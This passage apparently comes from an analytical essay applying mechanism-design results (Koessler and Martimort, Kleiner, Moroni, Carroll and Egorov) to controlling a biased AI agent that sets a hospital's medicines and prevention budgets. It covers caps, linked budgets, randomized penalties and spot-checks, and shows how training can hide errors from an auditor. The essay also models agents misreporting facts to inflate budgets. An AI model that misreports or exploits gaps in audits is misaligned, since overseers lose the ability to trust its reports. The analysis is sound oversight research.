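When the biases are nearly equal, the simple rule is close to optimal. Koessler and Martimort's bounds imply that it adds at most 1.5D² to the lowest achievable error. For biases of 0.28 and 0.32, that is at most 0.0024 on an error of 0.108. For biases of 0 and 0.3, the bound is too loose to be useful. The simple rule's error there is 0.036, about a quarter more than the 0.029 that the numerical solution gives for the best menu.

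### Before and after training

We can apply Koessler and Martimort's formulas to an agent before and after partial debiasing, although their work does not cover training. If the biases start at (0.3, 0.3), the best rule gives an error of 0.054 on each budget, or 0.108 in total.

After training, the director could let the agent set medicines freely while keeping the separate cap of 0.7 on prevention. The medicines error then falls to zero, the prevention error stays at 0.054, and the total halves.

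If the director instead requires equal budgets, the average bias is 0.15 and the cap rises to 0.85. The error is now 0.018 on each budget, or 0.036 in total. The prevention error has fallen by two-thirds, although the agent's bias on prevention is unchanged. The agent holds back on prevention because it can no longer raise that budget without also raising the medicines budget, where its view is accurate.

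The table compares total errors when the biases start at (b, b) and training changes them to (0, b).

| Bias b | Talk before | Talk after | Delegation before | Delegation after, medicines free | Delegation after, equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

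For small biases, letting the agent set the medicines budget freely cuts the error by about half, and requiring equal budgets cuts it by about three-quarters. The advantage of equal budgets disappears when b reaches 1/2. Beyond that point, it is better to fix the prevention budget at 1/2 and let the agent set medicines freely, because requiring equal budgets lets the prevention bias distort both.

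An auditor who sees only the medicines budget would drop the equal-budgets requirement, because the medicines error is 0.018 under that requirement and zero when the agent sets the medicines budget freely. Dropping the requirement would triple the prevention error.

If the biases start at (0.3, −0.3), they cancel when the budgets must be equal. The agent sets both budgets at θ, which is exactly what the director wants, so no cap is needed. Training that removes the medicines bias leaves an agent that wants to underspend on prevention by 0.3. With equal budgets, it now sets both 0.15 too low unless a floor prevents it. The best floor gives a total error of 0.036, and the best menu gives about 0.029. No menu can bring the error back to zero, because that would require budgets of exactly θ in every state, and an agent offered those budgets would choose the pair meant for a lower θ.

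### When different people control the two budgets

Only someone with authority over both budgets can require them to be equal. Suppose instead that one official oversees medicines and another oversees prevention, and each cares only about their own budget. Koessler and Martimort showed that if the agent deals with each official in private, each sets the same limit as if the other did not exist. With biases of (0, 0.3), the medicines official sets no limit and the prevention official sets a cap of 0.7. The errors are again zero and 0.054.

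This arrangement fails if both officials see the same report. Suppose the medicines official sets the budget at whatever figure the agent reports. The agent then reports θ, so the prevention official could set the prevention budget at the same figure instead of capping it. But the agent's report would then affect both budgets, and it would report θ + 0.15. The prevention official would gain, because the prevention error would fall from 0.054 to 0.020, but the medicines error would rise from zero to 0.020. Koessler and Martimort proved that when both officials respond to the same report, there is no equilibrium in which each commits to a definite rule that varies continuously with the report.

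A single director who lets the agent set the medicines budget freely faces the same temptation to correct the prevention budget, because the medicines budget reveals the right amount for prevention. The medicines budget stays accurate only if the director never uses it this way.

A limit on prevention can also affect medicines if the agent cares about the gap between the two budgets. Suppose it prefers a gap of 0.3 and gives any departure from that half as much weight as a miss on either budget. When θ is 0.8 and the cap holds prevention at 0.7, the agent sets medicines at 0.67, well below the right amount, to keep the gap from shrinking too much. Koessler and Martimort similarly found that a strict limit set by one official can harm another whose goals the agent shares.

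### If the director does not know how the facts are related

A director may not know whether the two budgets depend on the same fact. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who wants the best guarantee that holds for any distribution of the facts. If the biases are the same across decisions, setting a separate limit on each decision gives the best guarantee. The proof uses a worst case in which one random draw determines every fact. The hospital example with a shared fact and equal biases is such a case. There, the agent already wants the same spread between the two budgets as the director, so linking them doesn't help.

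After partial debiasing, the biases no longer match, and linking the decisions might then improve the guarantee. When the facts are independent, linking is worthwhile even if the biases are equal. Kleiner found that it remains valuable however large the bias, even when a director who handled each budget separately would give the agent no discretion.

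## How should discretion be limited when each decision has its own facts?

Suppose again that the right amounts for medicines and prevention are independent, each uniform on [0,1], and that the agent would overspend by b on each. If b is 1/2 or more and the director limits each budget separately, the best limits leave the agent no choice, fixing both budgets at 1/2. The total error is then 1/6.

The director can do better by fixing only the total. If the two budgets must add up to 1, the agent can raise one only by lowering the other. Because its biases are equal, it divides the money as the director would. The only remaining error is 1/12, which arises because the right total is sometimes more or less than 1. An adviser with a large bias achieved the same result by reporting the difference. At this level of bias the director doesn't need to commit to the rule, because the agent's choice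 reveals nothing about the right total.

When b is below 1/2, capping the total is better than fixing it. As with a single budget, the best cap equals the average of the right totals in the states where the cap binds. At b = 1/4 it is about 1.15. If the right amounts are 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would like 0.95 and 0.65, which exceeds the cap, so it sets 0.725 and 0.425. Both are only 0.025 too high. Under the best separate caps, 0.75 on each budget, it would spend 0.75 and 0.65. A cap on the total does worse when both needs are great. If the right amounts are both 0.9, the agent can spend only about 0.58 on each, compared with 0.75 under separate caps. On average the shared cap is better, with a total error of 0.064 against 0.083.

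### Why shared limits improve as decisions multiply

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, gave a general reason to expect linking to work. They studied groups whose members have private preferences and face many independent copies of the same decision.

In their first example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person's preference for b over a is −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely, and the aim is to choose the option with the higher total value to the two of them. With a single decision, everyone would claim to feel strongly, so those claims can't be trusted. The best feasible rule is an ordinary vote, with a coin toss if the two disagree. With two decisions, each person can also say which one matters more to them. They have no reason to lie, because claiming to care more about one decision means claiming to care less about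 the other.

Jackson and Sonnenschein consider a large number of decisions, K, and give each person a budget of claims that matches how often each preference is expected to occur. Each person must announce −2 on a quarter of the decisions, −1 on another quarter, and so on, and the group then treats the announcements as true. By the law of large numbers, the actual frequencies will be close to the expected ones, so a person who wants to be honest has to misstate only a small share of their preferences, and that share shrinks to zero as K grows.

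The harder part of the proof is showing that people want to be honest. Since everyone must use their whole budget of claims, the only way to lie is to swap claims between decisions. Someone who feels strongly about one decision and weakly about another would lose by swapping those two claims. More generally, the result requires a target rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If a person could gain by swapping claims, the target rule would not be efficient. Under the theorem, every equilibrium approaches the target outcome, and groups cannot gain much by coordinating their lies. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, corrected a bound on the number of lies but confirmed that the theorem holds.

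Jackson and Sonnenschein credit an earlier, simpler version of the idea to Robert Townsend, who in 1982 studied risk sharing between two people, one with a steady income and one with an uncertain income. The second person would always like to report a bad year and receive help, but limiting how many bad years they can report makes the arrangement nearly efficient.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital, although it has a single agent. If the hospital had many budgets, the director could tell the agent how many must be high, middling and low, and let it decide which are which. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's complete ranking is the finest version of this quota, with one budget at each level. A fixed total restricts the agent less, because the agent can also choose how far apart the budgets are. With N independent uniform facts, equal biases and equal weights, the error per budget is 1/(12N)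 under a fixed total and 1/(6(N + 1)) under a ranking. With 19 budgets, that is 0.0044 against 0.0083. But the advantage of a fixed total depends on the agent's loss being quadratic, while Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas work for many other kinds of preference.

### A ceiling on the average

A cap becomes more useful than a fixed total when the biases are modest. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) extended the idea of capping a biased agent to several decisions. If the agent's biases are constant, the best rule can be a ceiling on a weighted average of the decisions, which lets the agent offset an increase in one with a decrease in another. As *Prior-Free Delegation* notes, Frankel proved that such a ceiling is exactly optimal when losses are quadratic and the facts are independent and normally distributed. With many independent decisions, caps bring the principal close to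 the result it would get if it knew all the facts. Frankel's applications include capital investment, tariffs and the regulation of a monopoly's prices.

The normal case is easy to calculate because independent normal facts with the same variance have the same distribution along every direction. Suppose there are N of them, each with variance 1, and the agent has the same bias b on every decision. The agent and the director then disagree only about total spending. Along that direction, the facts still have variance 1, and the bias is b√N, the length of the bias vector. The director caps total spending, as in a problem with one decision, and leaves everything else to the agent. Fixing total spending would leave an error of 1, so the total error under the best cap never exceeds 1, however many decisions there are. With a separate cap on each decision, the total error grows in proportion to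 N.

The table shows the error when the bias is half a standard deviation.

| Number of biased decisions | Error per decision, separate caps | Error per decision, one shared cap | Total error, one shared cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.242 | 0.143 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.242 | 0.049 | 0.98 |

The table, read from the bottom up, also shows what happens as training removes biases one at a time. Decisions on which the agent has no bias need no limit, so the shared cap covers only the decisions where bias remains. If training reduces the number of biased decisions from ten to two, the total error falls from 0.89 to 0.42. But the error on each remaining decision more than doubles, from 0.089 to 0.212, because only one other decision now competes with it for money under the cap, instead of nine.

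These results assume that the director knows how the facts are distributed and that the facts are independent. If a harsh winter raised every need at once, a ceiling on the average would be far too tight. According to *Prior-Free Delegation*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2026) calculated how much harm quotas can do when the director gets the expected frequencies wrong or there are only a few decisions, and showed that no other way of linking the decisions gives a better guarantee.

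### How Kleiner finds the best rule

A ceiling on the average is not always the best rule. To compare it with every alternative, including rules that involve chance, Kleiner describes each rule by the payoff it gives the agent.

Let x = θ + b be the agent's ideal pair of budgets. Suppose one option on the director's menu leads to average budgets of μ = (μ1, μ2), with a total variance of v because the exact budgets are partly random. An ordinary option has v = 0. The agent's expected loss from choosing this option is

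|μ − x|² + v = |x|² − 2μ·x + |μ|² + v.

The agent can't affect |x|², so it picks the option with the highest value of

μ·x − (|μ|² + v)/2.

For any given option, this is a linear function of x, so its graph is a flat, tilted plane above the possible ideals. At each x, the agent picks the option whose plane is highest. Its payoff, U(x), is therefore a surface made of the highest parts of these planes. Such a surface is always *convex*, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards. The slope of U at any point gives the average budgets the agent chooses there.

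With full discretion the agent would choose x itself and get |x|²/2, and no menu can give it more. Kleiner's key result is that every convex function that never exceeds this full-discretion payoff corresponds to some menu, and every menu corresponds to such a function. The bound must hold for every conceivable ideal, including those that no state produces. The director's problem is then to choose the best of these functions.

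For one budget with a cap at c, for example, U equals the full-discretion payoff x²/2 up to c, because the agent gets the budget it wants. Above c, every state leads to the same budget, so U follows the straight line tangent to the parabola at c.

In these terms, the director's expected loss is a constant minus twice the average of

U(x) − b·∇U(x),

where ∇U is the slope of U, and so stands for the budgets the agent chooses. The director gains when the agent does well, because both dislike misses, but loses when the agent's choices move in the direction of its bias. For a uniform state, the average slope along any line across the square depends only on the values of U at the two ends of the line. The director's objective is therefore a weighted average of the values of U. It puts a positive weight on every state in the square, an additional positive weight on the two edges where one of the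 right amounts is 0, and a negative weight on the two edges where one of them is 1.

In Kleiner's test, a menu is optimal if these weights can be rearranged into new positive weights that meet three conditions: the change never lowers the weighted average of a convex function, it leaves the weighted average of this menu's U unchanged, and all the new weight lies where U equals the full-discretion payoff. No other menu can then do better. The change cannot lower another menu's weighted average, and under the new weights that average cannot exceed U's, because no menu can give more than the full-discretion payoff.

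The fixed total of 1 passes this test when b is at least 1/2. All states with the same difference between the right amounts lead to the same pair of budgets, so U is straight along the line these states form. The weights on the line balance at the point where the agent's ideal total is exactly 1. An agent with that ideal gets what it wants, so U equals the full-discretion payoff there. Since the agent's ideal total is at least 1 in every state, the balance point is at or beyond the lower end of the line. Moving the weight there spreads it outwards, which can only raise the average of a convex function. So the fixed total is better than any other rule, including random ones, and its error of 1/12 is the lowest the director can achieve with an agent this biased.

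### Why the prices in a budget must match the biases

A budget can weight decisions differently, with the rule w1y1 + w2y2 ≤ c. In Kleiner's model, such a budget can be optimal only if the weights are proportional to the biases.

When the budget binds, the agent spends up to the limit and chooses only how to divide the money. It divides the money as the director would if its bias vector is at right angles to the budget line, which requires the prices to have the same ratio as the biases. Suppose the biases are 0.4 on medicines and 0.2 on prevention, and the director caps the unweighted sum of the two amounts. Whenever the cap binds, the agent shifts 0.1 from prevention to medicines, compared with what the director would want for the same total. If the director instead sets the price of medicines in the budget at twice that of prevention, the shift disappears, because the budget line then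 runs along the direction of agreement.

When training changes the biases from (b, b) to (0, b), the weight on medicines in the budget should fall to zero. The budget then only caps prevention, so it no longer links the two decisions.

### When the best set of permitted budgets is not convex

Kleiner found that when biases are small, the best set of permitted pairs of budgets is not convex. The agent may be allowed to choose either of two pairs but not the pair halfway between them, a rule that would be hard to think of without the theory.

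For intuition, suppose the director knows the difference between the right amounts but not their total. If the difference is close to 1, one amount must be near 1 and the other near 0, so the total must be close to 1 and the director should fix it at 1. If the difference is zero, the total could be anything from 0 to 2, so the director should allow a higher total. At b = 1/4, the best cap on the total would be 1.5 when the difference is zero. The cap would fall steadily as the difference grew, reach 1 at a difference of 1/2 and stay there. The permitted area would therefore bulge outwards in the middle and have a straight edge on either side, making it non-convex where the bulge meets those edges.

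The director can't use exactly these caps, because the agent could make the two budgets more alike to qualify for a higher total. But the calculation gives a lower limit on the error, since a director who knows less can't do better than one who knows the difference. For b up to 1/2, the lower limit on the total error is

2b² − 16b³/3 + 4b⁴.

At b = 1/4 this is 0.057. The best cap on the total leaves an error of 0.064, so a more elaborate rule could remove at most about a tenth of it.

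### The hospital before and after training

Kleiner's model can be used to compare the agent before and after partial debiasing, though he does not study training. After training, the agent has no bias on medicines, and the director lets it set that budget freely and caps prevention at 1 − b. The table gives the error under this rule and under both kinds of cap for the untrained agent. The figures for prevention before training are for whichever kind of cap gives the lower total error, assuming the director treats the two budgets alike.

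| Bias b | Total before, separate caps | Total before, cap on the sum | Lower limit before | Prevention before | Prevention after (also the total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.108 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
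| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

For biases below about 0.15, a cap on the sum is slightly worse than separate caps. It binds only when the combined need is high, so it does nothing to stop overspending when one budget should be large and the other small. Linking the budgets still helps at these biases, but it requires one of Kleiner's more complicated rules.

Training reduces the total error when b is below 1/2 and leaves it at 1/12 when b is 1/2 or more. But training raises the prevention error when linking the decisions would otherwise reduce error substantially. At b = 1/4, the prevention error rises from 0.032 to 0.042, although the agent's bias on prevention has not changed. At b = 1/2, it doubles from 1/24 to 1/12. The auditor can check only medicines, where the error disappears.

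With independent facts and equal weights, the director can't gain by using medicines to restrain the trained agent. The untrained agent was willing to give up some medicines spending, which the director thought too high anyway, in return for more prevention spending. The trained agent already wants the right amount of medicines. The director could still threaten to set the wrong medicines budget when the agent asked for a lot of prevention, but that would hurt the director exactly as much as the agent.

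Such threats never help the director. Suppose the director could observe the right medicines figure directly. Setting the medicines budget e away from that figure would add e² to both parties' losses, as would random variation with a variance of e² in the prevention budget. Goltsman and colleagues proved that randomness cannot improve on a simple cap for a single uniformly distributed fact, so spoiling medicines can't either. A director who has to rely on the agent for the medicines figure can do no better than one who observes it, and the simple rule already does as well. The result is different when both budgets depend on the same fact, as in Koessler and Martimort's model, because an accurate medicines figure is then also the right prevention figure.

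The director also has to change the rule when training changes the agent. Suppose b is 1/4 and the director keeps the old cap of 1.15 on the sum. When the cap binds, the trained agent takes half of the required cut from medicines, which it would otherwise set correctly. The medicines error is 0.030, almost as high as before training, and an auditor might conclude that the training had failed. The prevention error is 0.038, so the total is 0.068. This is slightly more than the 0.064 before training and much more than the 0.042 the director could have achieved by switching to a cap on prevention alone.

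### Putting the risk where the principal minds it least

So far, the director and the agent have given medicines the same importance relative to prevention. Suppose instead that the director's loss is

w(y1 − θ1)² + (y2 − θ2)²,

with w below 1, while the trained agent still gives both budgets equal weight. A miss on medicines now costs the agent more than it costs the director, so the threat of one becomes worth using. Kleiner's Proposition 3 establishes that if the principal cares little enough about the decision on which the two agree, every optimal mechanism involves randomness. The principal can put the risk in that decision and use it to discipline the agent on the other.

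Economists sometimes compare this to *burning money*, in which a party gives up something of value that nobody else receives, and the prospect of the loss changes how that party behaves. *Prior-Free Delegation* describes random variation in a decision in these terms. The randomness matters because the agent could undo a predictable distortion. If the director always cut the medicines figure by 0.1 when the agent asked for a large prevention budget, the agent would report a figure 0.1 higher. It cannot offset a coin toss that makes the budget either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low.

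The principle is easiest to see in a rule that makes the agent choose exactly the right prevention budget. Let the agent report the medicines figure and choose any prevention budget y2, and add a random error to medicines with mean zero and variance 2b·y2. The agent's expected loss is then

(y2 − θ2 − b)² + 2b·y2,

which is smallest at y2 = θ2. Each extra unit of prevention brings enough extra risk to cancel the agent's bias, so the prevention error is zero. The variance on medicines averages b, which costs the director wb. If b = 0.1 and w = 0.02, the director's loss is 0.002, compared with 0.0087 under the cap on prevention.

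But the average error in the medicines budget is 0.1, which is higher than the 0.083 the director would get by fixing medicines at 1/2 and ignoring the agent. The random error would also need a standard deviation of 0.45 at the top of the prevention range, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule would therefore sometimes call for negative spending, which the theory allows but a hospital would not.

A less extreme version uses risk only for large requests. For the hospital's uniform facts, the calculus of variations shows that some risk in medicines helps once w is below 1/2. If b = 0.1 and w = 0.2, the best rule lets the agent spend up to 0.6 on prevention without adding any risk to medicines. Above that, the variance on medicines is one-third of the square of the excess. The agent's prevention budget then rises by only 0.75 for each unit of additional need, reaching 0.975 in the neediest state.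 The standard deviation on medicines never exceeds 0.22. The prevention error falls from 0.0087 under the best cap to 0.0064, and the director's total loss, including the loss from the risk in medicines, falls from 0.0087 to 0.0079. The benefit is therefore only about 9% for a director who cares a fifth as much about medicines as about prevention. Even these smaller errors could sometimes take the medicines budget below zero, and avoiding that would reduce the benefit further.

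The earlier comparison of the agent before and after training does not hold in these cases. An untrained agent also dislikes risk in medicines, so the director can discipline it in the same way. If the director cares very little about medicines, the prevention error can be close to zero both before and after training, and training no longer increases it. For intermediate weights, the best rule for the untrained agent combines linking with risk, and the comparison must be recalculated for each weight.

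A principal may also have a reason to randomize a single decision if it does not know how the facts are distributed. For a single budget with b = 1/4, the best cap guarantees an expected squared miss of at most 0.0625 in every state. The lotteries derived in *Prior-Free Delegation* lower that bound to 0.059. If a director instead does not know the agent's bias, rankings, quotas and budgets can be the safest rules, as Frankel (2011) found in *Aligned Delegation*.

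### What this would require of an AI agent

The rules that use risk work only if the agent's choices respond to risk. An AI agent choosing the prevention budget would have to recognize that a higher figure makes the medicines budget less reliable, and count that as a drawback. An agent with no stake in medicines would ignore the risk, however accurate its medicines figures were. An audit of those figures would not reveal the problem, but the director could detect it by varying the risk and checking whether the agent's prevention requests changed.

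The director also has to carry out the threat. Once the agent has reported the right medicines figure and chosen a prevention budget, the director gains nothing from the random error and would rather use the accurate figure. An agent that expected this would ask for more prevention spending from the start. The hospital could have software draw the error and set the budget automatically, but this would work only if the director could not override it. Forbidding overrides would be hard to defend if the error left patients without medicines the hospital knew they needed.

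Capping the total requires less of both sides. The agent only has to prefer a sensible division of the money it is allowed to spend, and the director only has to refuse requests above the cap. But the director must still be willing to keep to the cap after seeing how the agent divides the money. At b = 1/4, if the agent sets two equal budgets that add up to the cap of 1.15, the right total could be anything from 0.65 to 2. It averages about 1.33, so the director would want to raise both budgets. If the agent spends the full 1.15 but sets the budgets at least 0.65 apart, the right total averages 1, and the director would want to cut them. Below the cap, the director would be tempted, as usual, to subtract the agent's bias. An agent that expected any of these changes would adjust its requests, and the director would lose the benefit of delegating.

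## Can control over the measured decision secure honesty about the other?

So far, the medicines budget has been the measured decision because an auditor can check the right amount against the pharmacy's records. How much those records help with the prevention budget depends on when they arrive and who uses them. The director might see the right medicines figure before setting the budgets, or the hospital might get it afterwards and use it to reward or penalise the adviser. Or the developer alone might use such figures to score the adviser during training, with no checks after deployment.

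### When the director sees the medicines figure first

Suppose the untrained adviser has a bias of 0.3 on both budgets, and the right amounts are 0.6 for medicines and 0.4 for prevention. If the director knows neither amount, the adviser can credibly report the difference, 0.2. Falsely claiming that prevention needs 0.1 more than medicines would move 0.15 from medicines to prevention, which would not help the adviser because it wants 0.3 more for each.

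If the director already knows that medicines needs 0.6, that budget stays at 0.6 whatever the adviser says. The same false comparison would now lead a director who trusted it to believe that prevention needs 0.7, which is what the adviser wants to spend. Since the adviser now loses nothing by lying, the director has no reason to believe the comparison.

The adviser is back to one-dimensional talk about prevention, which conveys no information once b is at least 1/4. Training the adviser as well would make no difference, because its bias on medicines concerns a budget it can't influence.

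Like training, seeing the medicines figure therefore eliminates the medicines error but increases the prevention error when the bias is above about 0.14. A director who cares mostly about prevention may do better to set both budgets before looking at the records, provided the adviser believes the director won't look.

Better checking can make advice less informative in other settings too. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) studies a sender who addresses a large audience whose members each decide whether to verify. When verification becomes easier, the sender's best public message becomes less informative.

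### When the records arrive later

If the records arrive after the director has set the budgets, the director can ask for the medicines figure, with a penalty if the records contradict it, or ask only for the difference. A large enough penalty makes the adviser report θ1 truthfully, but the director then knows θ1 when setting the budgets, so the comparison loses its credibility as before. Asking only for the difference leaves an error of 1/24 on each budget. The records can't confirm the difference, but the adviser has no reason to misstate it.

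Even the medicines figure is less reliable when the penalty is small. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik found that a sender who is penalized for misreporting a single fact almost always inflates its claims. However large the penalty, the sender still uses the same highest claims for different states.

When the two facts are independent, the medicines records don't show whether the prevention figure is honest, so the hospital cannot use them to penalize a false one. The hospital could charge the adviser for each unit of prevention the adviser requests, if the adviser cared about such a charge. The right rate would cancel the adviser's bias, but the charge would work just as well without any records.

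When developers use the records only for training, the director has nothing to check the agent against later and must rely on the training having worked. Successful training removes the agent's bias on medicines, whereas letting the director see the figure leaves that bias in place. This difference matters if the director can commit to how the medicines budget will respond to what the agent says about prevention.

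### Using a conflict as a lever

Moroni's *Multi-dimensional communication with limited commitment* studies a principal who makes several decisions but can make a binding promise about only one. The agent knows one fact about each decision. The principal first announces how decision 1 will depend on the agent's message, then hears the message and makes the other decisions as it thinks best. Both parties have quadratic losses, each fact has finitely many possible values, and on every decision the principal's ideal choice is higher when the agent's is higher.

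Moroni proves that if the two parties disagree enough about decision 1, the principal can get its ideal outcome on every other decision. As the disagreement grows, decision 1 approaches the level the principal would choose without any information about it. When the disagreement is large, the principal therefore learns everything about the other decisions and gives up almost nothing on decision 1 compared with choosing it uninformed.

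The reason is that a quadratic loss gets steeper further from the ideal. If medicines is 0.9 below what the agent wants, raising it by 0.1 reduces the agent's loss by 0.17. If it is only 0.1 below, the same increase reduces the loss by 0.01. In a diagram with one decision on each axis, the agent's indifference curves are circles around its ideal. Far from the centre, a small step in the committed decision can compensate the agent for a large change in the other. The small step has little effect on the principal's loss because the principal's own ideal is nearby.

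In one of Moroni's examples, a doctor works for a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a US insurer that provides care itself. Each of two patients needs either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the doctor knows which. The HMO can't make one patient's treatment depend on the other's, but it can decide how much paperwork the doctor has to do. Suppose the treatments cost 0 and 1, the doctor would like to spend 1 more than the HMO on each patient, and the HMO wants 10 units more paperwork than the doctor does. The doctor would normally claim that both patients need the expensive treatment. Requiring an extra 0.05 units of paperwork for each expensive treatment is enough to prevent this.

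To prove the theorem, Moroni first shows that it is enough to deter lies that change one fact to a neighbouring value, then finds a rule that works when the two parties disagree only about decision 1. As that disagreement grows, their disagreements about the other decisions become small in comparison, so a slightly adjusted rule still works. The paper is an undated preliminary draft whose latest references are from 2017, and no later version seems to have appeared, but readers can check the mechanism directly in the hospital example.

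### What training would take away

Suppose the director sees θ1 and can commit to a rule for medicines, but sets prevention freely after hearing the agent. The agent reports a prevention figure r, and the director believes it and sets prevention at r. The rule sets medicines at θ1 + e(r), where e is a deliberate departure from the right amount. The agent's loss is

(r − θ2 − b2)² + (b1 − e(r))².

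The director chooses e(r) so that (b1 − e(r))² = K + 2b2r, where K is a constant. Substituting this into the agent's loss gives (r − θ2)² plus terms that do not depend on r, so the agent minimizes its loss by reporting θ2 exactly. Medicines gets slightly more than it needs when the agent asks for little prevention, and slightly less when the agent asks for a lot.

With the best choice of K, the departure runs from b2/(2b1) above the right medicines budget to the same amount below it, and

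total error = (b2/b1)²/12.

This holds as long as b2 is at most 2b1². All of the error is on medicines. The table shows the results for a prevention bias of 0.3.

| Bias on medicines | Largest departure on medicines | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

If training removes the medicines bias, a wrong medicines budget hurts both parties equally, so the director can no longer use it to secure honesty about prevention. With a prevention bias of 1/4 or more, the director can do no better than set medicines correctly and prevention at 1/2, which gives an error of 0.083. Training that changes the biases from (0.9, 0.3) to (0, 0.3) therefore raises the total error from 0.009 to 0.083. Even if the director could also commit to a cap on prevention, the error would still be 0.054.

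Moroni does not discuss training, but one can infer from the model that removing a large conflict over a decision the principal controls can also remove the principal's leverage over decisions where a conflict remains. This leverage is valuable only if the agent is considerably more biased on medicines than on prevention. When the two biases are equal and at least 1/2, the rule gives a total error of 1/12, no better than setting medicines correctly and ignoring the agent's advice on prevention.

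It is also much less valuable if the director can't see the right medicines figure. Under Moroni's theorem, medicines then stays close to its average level whatever the patients need, so the medicines error is about 1/12 and the prevention error is zero. With a large prevention bias, training instead makes the medicines error zero and the prevention error about 1/12, so the total is about the same. The result also depends partly on the assumption of finitely many values. Agents with different medicines needs value a given concession differently, and gaps between the possible prevention figures allow one rule to deter them all.

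As with the random errors in medicines discussed earlier, the director must be willing to set a medicines budget that everyone knows is wrong, but here the departures shrink as the conflict grows. The director needs no commitment on prevention, because after learning θ2, the director wants to set prevention to θ2.

### Checking one fact at random

A principal without this kind of control may still get honest answers by checking one fact, if the agent can't be sure which one. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a firm interviewing a programmer. The candidate's skills in maths and coding are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the candidate wants the firm to believe that their sum is as high as possible. The firm has time to test only one skill.

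If the firm always tests maths, it learns nothing about coding. It learns more by letting the candidate choose the test, because a candidate who chooses maths must be better at maths than at coding. But the firm can learn both skills exactly by asking the candidate what share of their total skill is in maths, then testing maths with that probability.

Suppose the candidate's skills are 0.8 in maths and 0.4 in coding. An honest candidate reports a maths share of 2/3. If the firm then tests maths and finds 0.8, it infers 0.4 for coding, and if it tests coding and finds 0.4, it infers 0.8 for maths. Either way it believes the total is 1.2. If the candidate instead claims that the two skills are equal, each test is equally likely. A maths test makes the firm believe the total is 1.6, and a coding test makes it believe the total is 0.8. The average is still 1.2, as it is for every other false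 share, so the candidate gains nothing by lying.

Carroll and Egorov worked out when checking a single skill is enough for the firm to learn all of them. With two skills, the payoff from seeming good at both must not exceed the sum of the payoffs from seeming good at each one with the other at zero. With any number of skills, one check is enough if the skills are substitutes, meaning that improving one is worth less when the others are high. If they are strict complements, full learning is impossible. For example, if the candidate's payoff is the lower of two skills, a candidate with 1 in one skill and 0 in the other earns nothing by being honest. Such a candidate would claim 1 in both unless the firm was certain to test the skill at 0. That could be either skill, and the firm cannot be certain to test both with one check.

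The scheme does not require the firm to know how skills are distributed. When payoffs are additive, as in the example, the firm also doesn't have to commit to its testing probabilities, because it expects to reach the same conclusion whichever skill it tests.

Unlike this candidate, the hospital's agent wants spending that depends on the facts. Carroll and Egorov extend their result to such cases if pretending to be another type is never better than the honest outcomes of both types. The hospital's agent doesn't meet this condition, because it would get exactly the budgets it wants by claiming θ + b. Their method can still be adapted if the director can commit to setting both budgets to zero after discovering any lie.

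Zero budgets would raise an honest agent's loss by

(θ1² + 2b1θ1) + (θ2² + 2b2θ2).

If the director checks each fact with a probability proportional to its term in this sum, calculated from the agent's reports, the agent does best by being honest, however large its positive biases are. For reports of 0.7 and 0.4 and biases of 0.5, the terms are 1.19 and 0.56, so the director checks medicines 68% of the time and prevention 32%. Both budgets are then exactly right, whereas without checks, an adviser with biases this large could reveal only the difference.

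### When only one fact can ever be checked

The hospital can't use this scheme, because it has no record of how much prevention was needed. If the agent knows that any check will be of the medicines figure, it can misstate the prevention figure without risk. As Carroll and Egorov note, a receiver who chooses in advance which dimension to check learns only that dimension, at least if the dimensions are uncorrelated.

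Talk can be useful when it changes what the receiver checks. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a buyer who can inspect one attribute of a product before deciding whether to buy it. The seller always wants a sale, so without inspection nothing the seller said could affect the decision. With inspection, the seller can say which attributes are best, and the buyer checks one of them and buys only if it is good. The buyer does not commit to any rule in advance.

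In Ball and Gao's numerical example, a product has four attributes. The number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four, and each good one is worth 1 to the buyer. At a price of 1.5, a buyer who checks an attribute at random buys half the time. If the seller names the best attribute and the buyer checks it, the chance of a sale rises to 80%, and the buyer's average gain rises from 0.75 to 0.80. At prices above 1.67, naming a single attribute no longer works, because the buyer would rather check one that the seller didn't name. The seller must then name the best two or three and let the buyer choose which of them to check.

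The buyer still doesn't learn everything. A seller can send the same message as a seller whose product has one more good attribute, and the check exposes this only if it falls on the missing attribute. Ball and Gao show that the chance of a sale therefore can't rise more than proportionally with the number of good attributes. Carroll and Egorov's condition for full learning fails in this setting. If the buyer could check only one particular attribute, the seller couldn't influence which attribute was checked, and its advice would be worthless.

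Fixing the check in advance can still be better than letting the informed party choose the evidence. In *Selected Facts* (Antić and Chakraborty, 2024), a sender commits to a reporting plan and must support each recommendation with a limited number of true facts. When the state has several separate aspects and the sender must reveal a fixed number of them, the receiver does best to specify in advance which ones.

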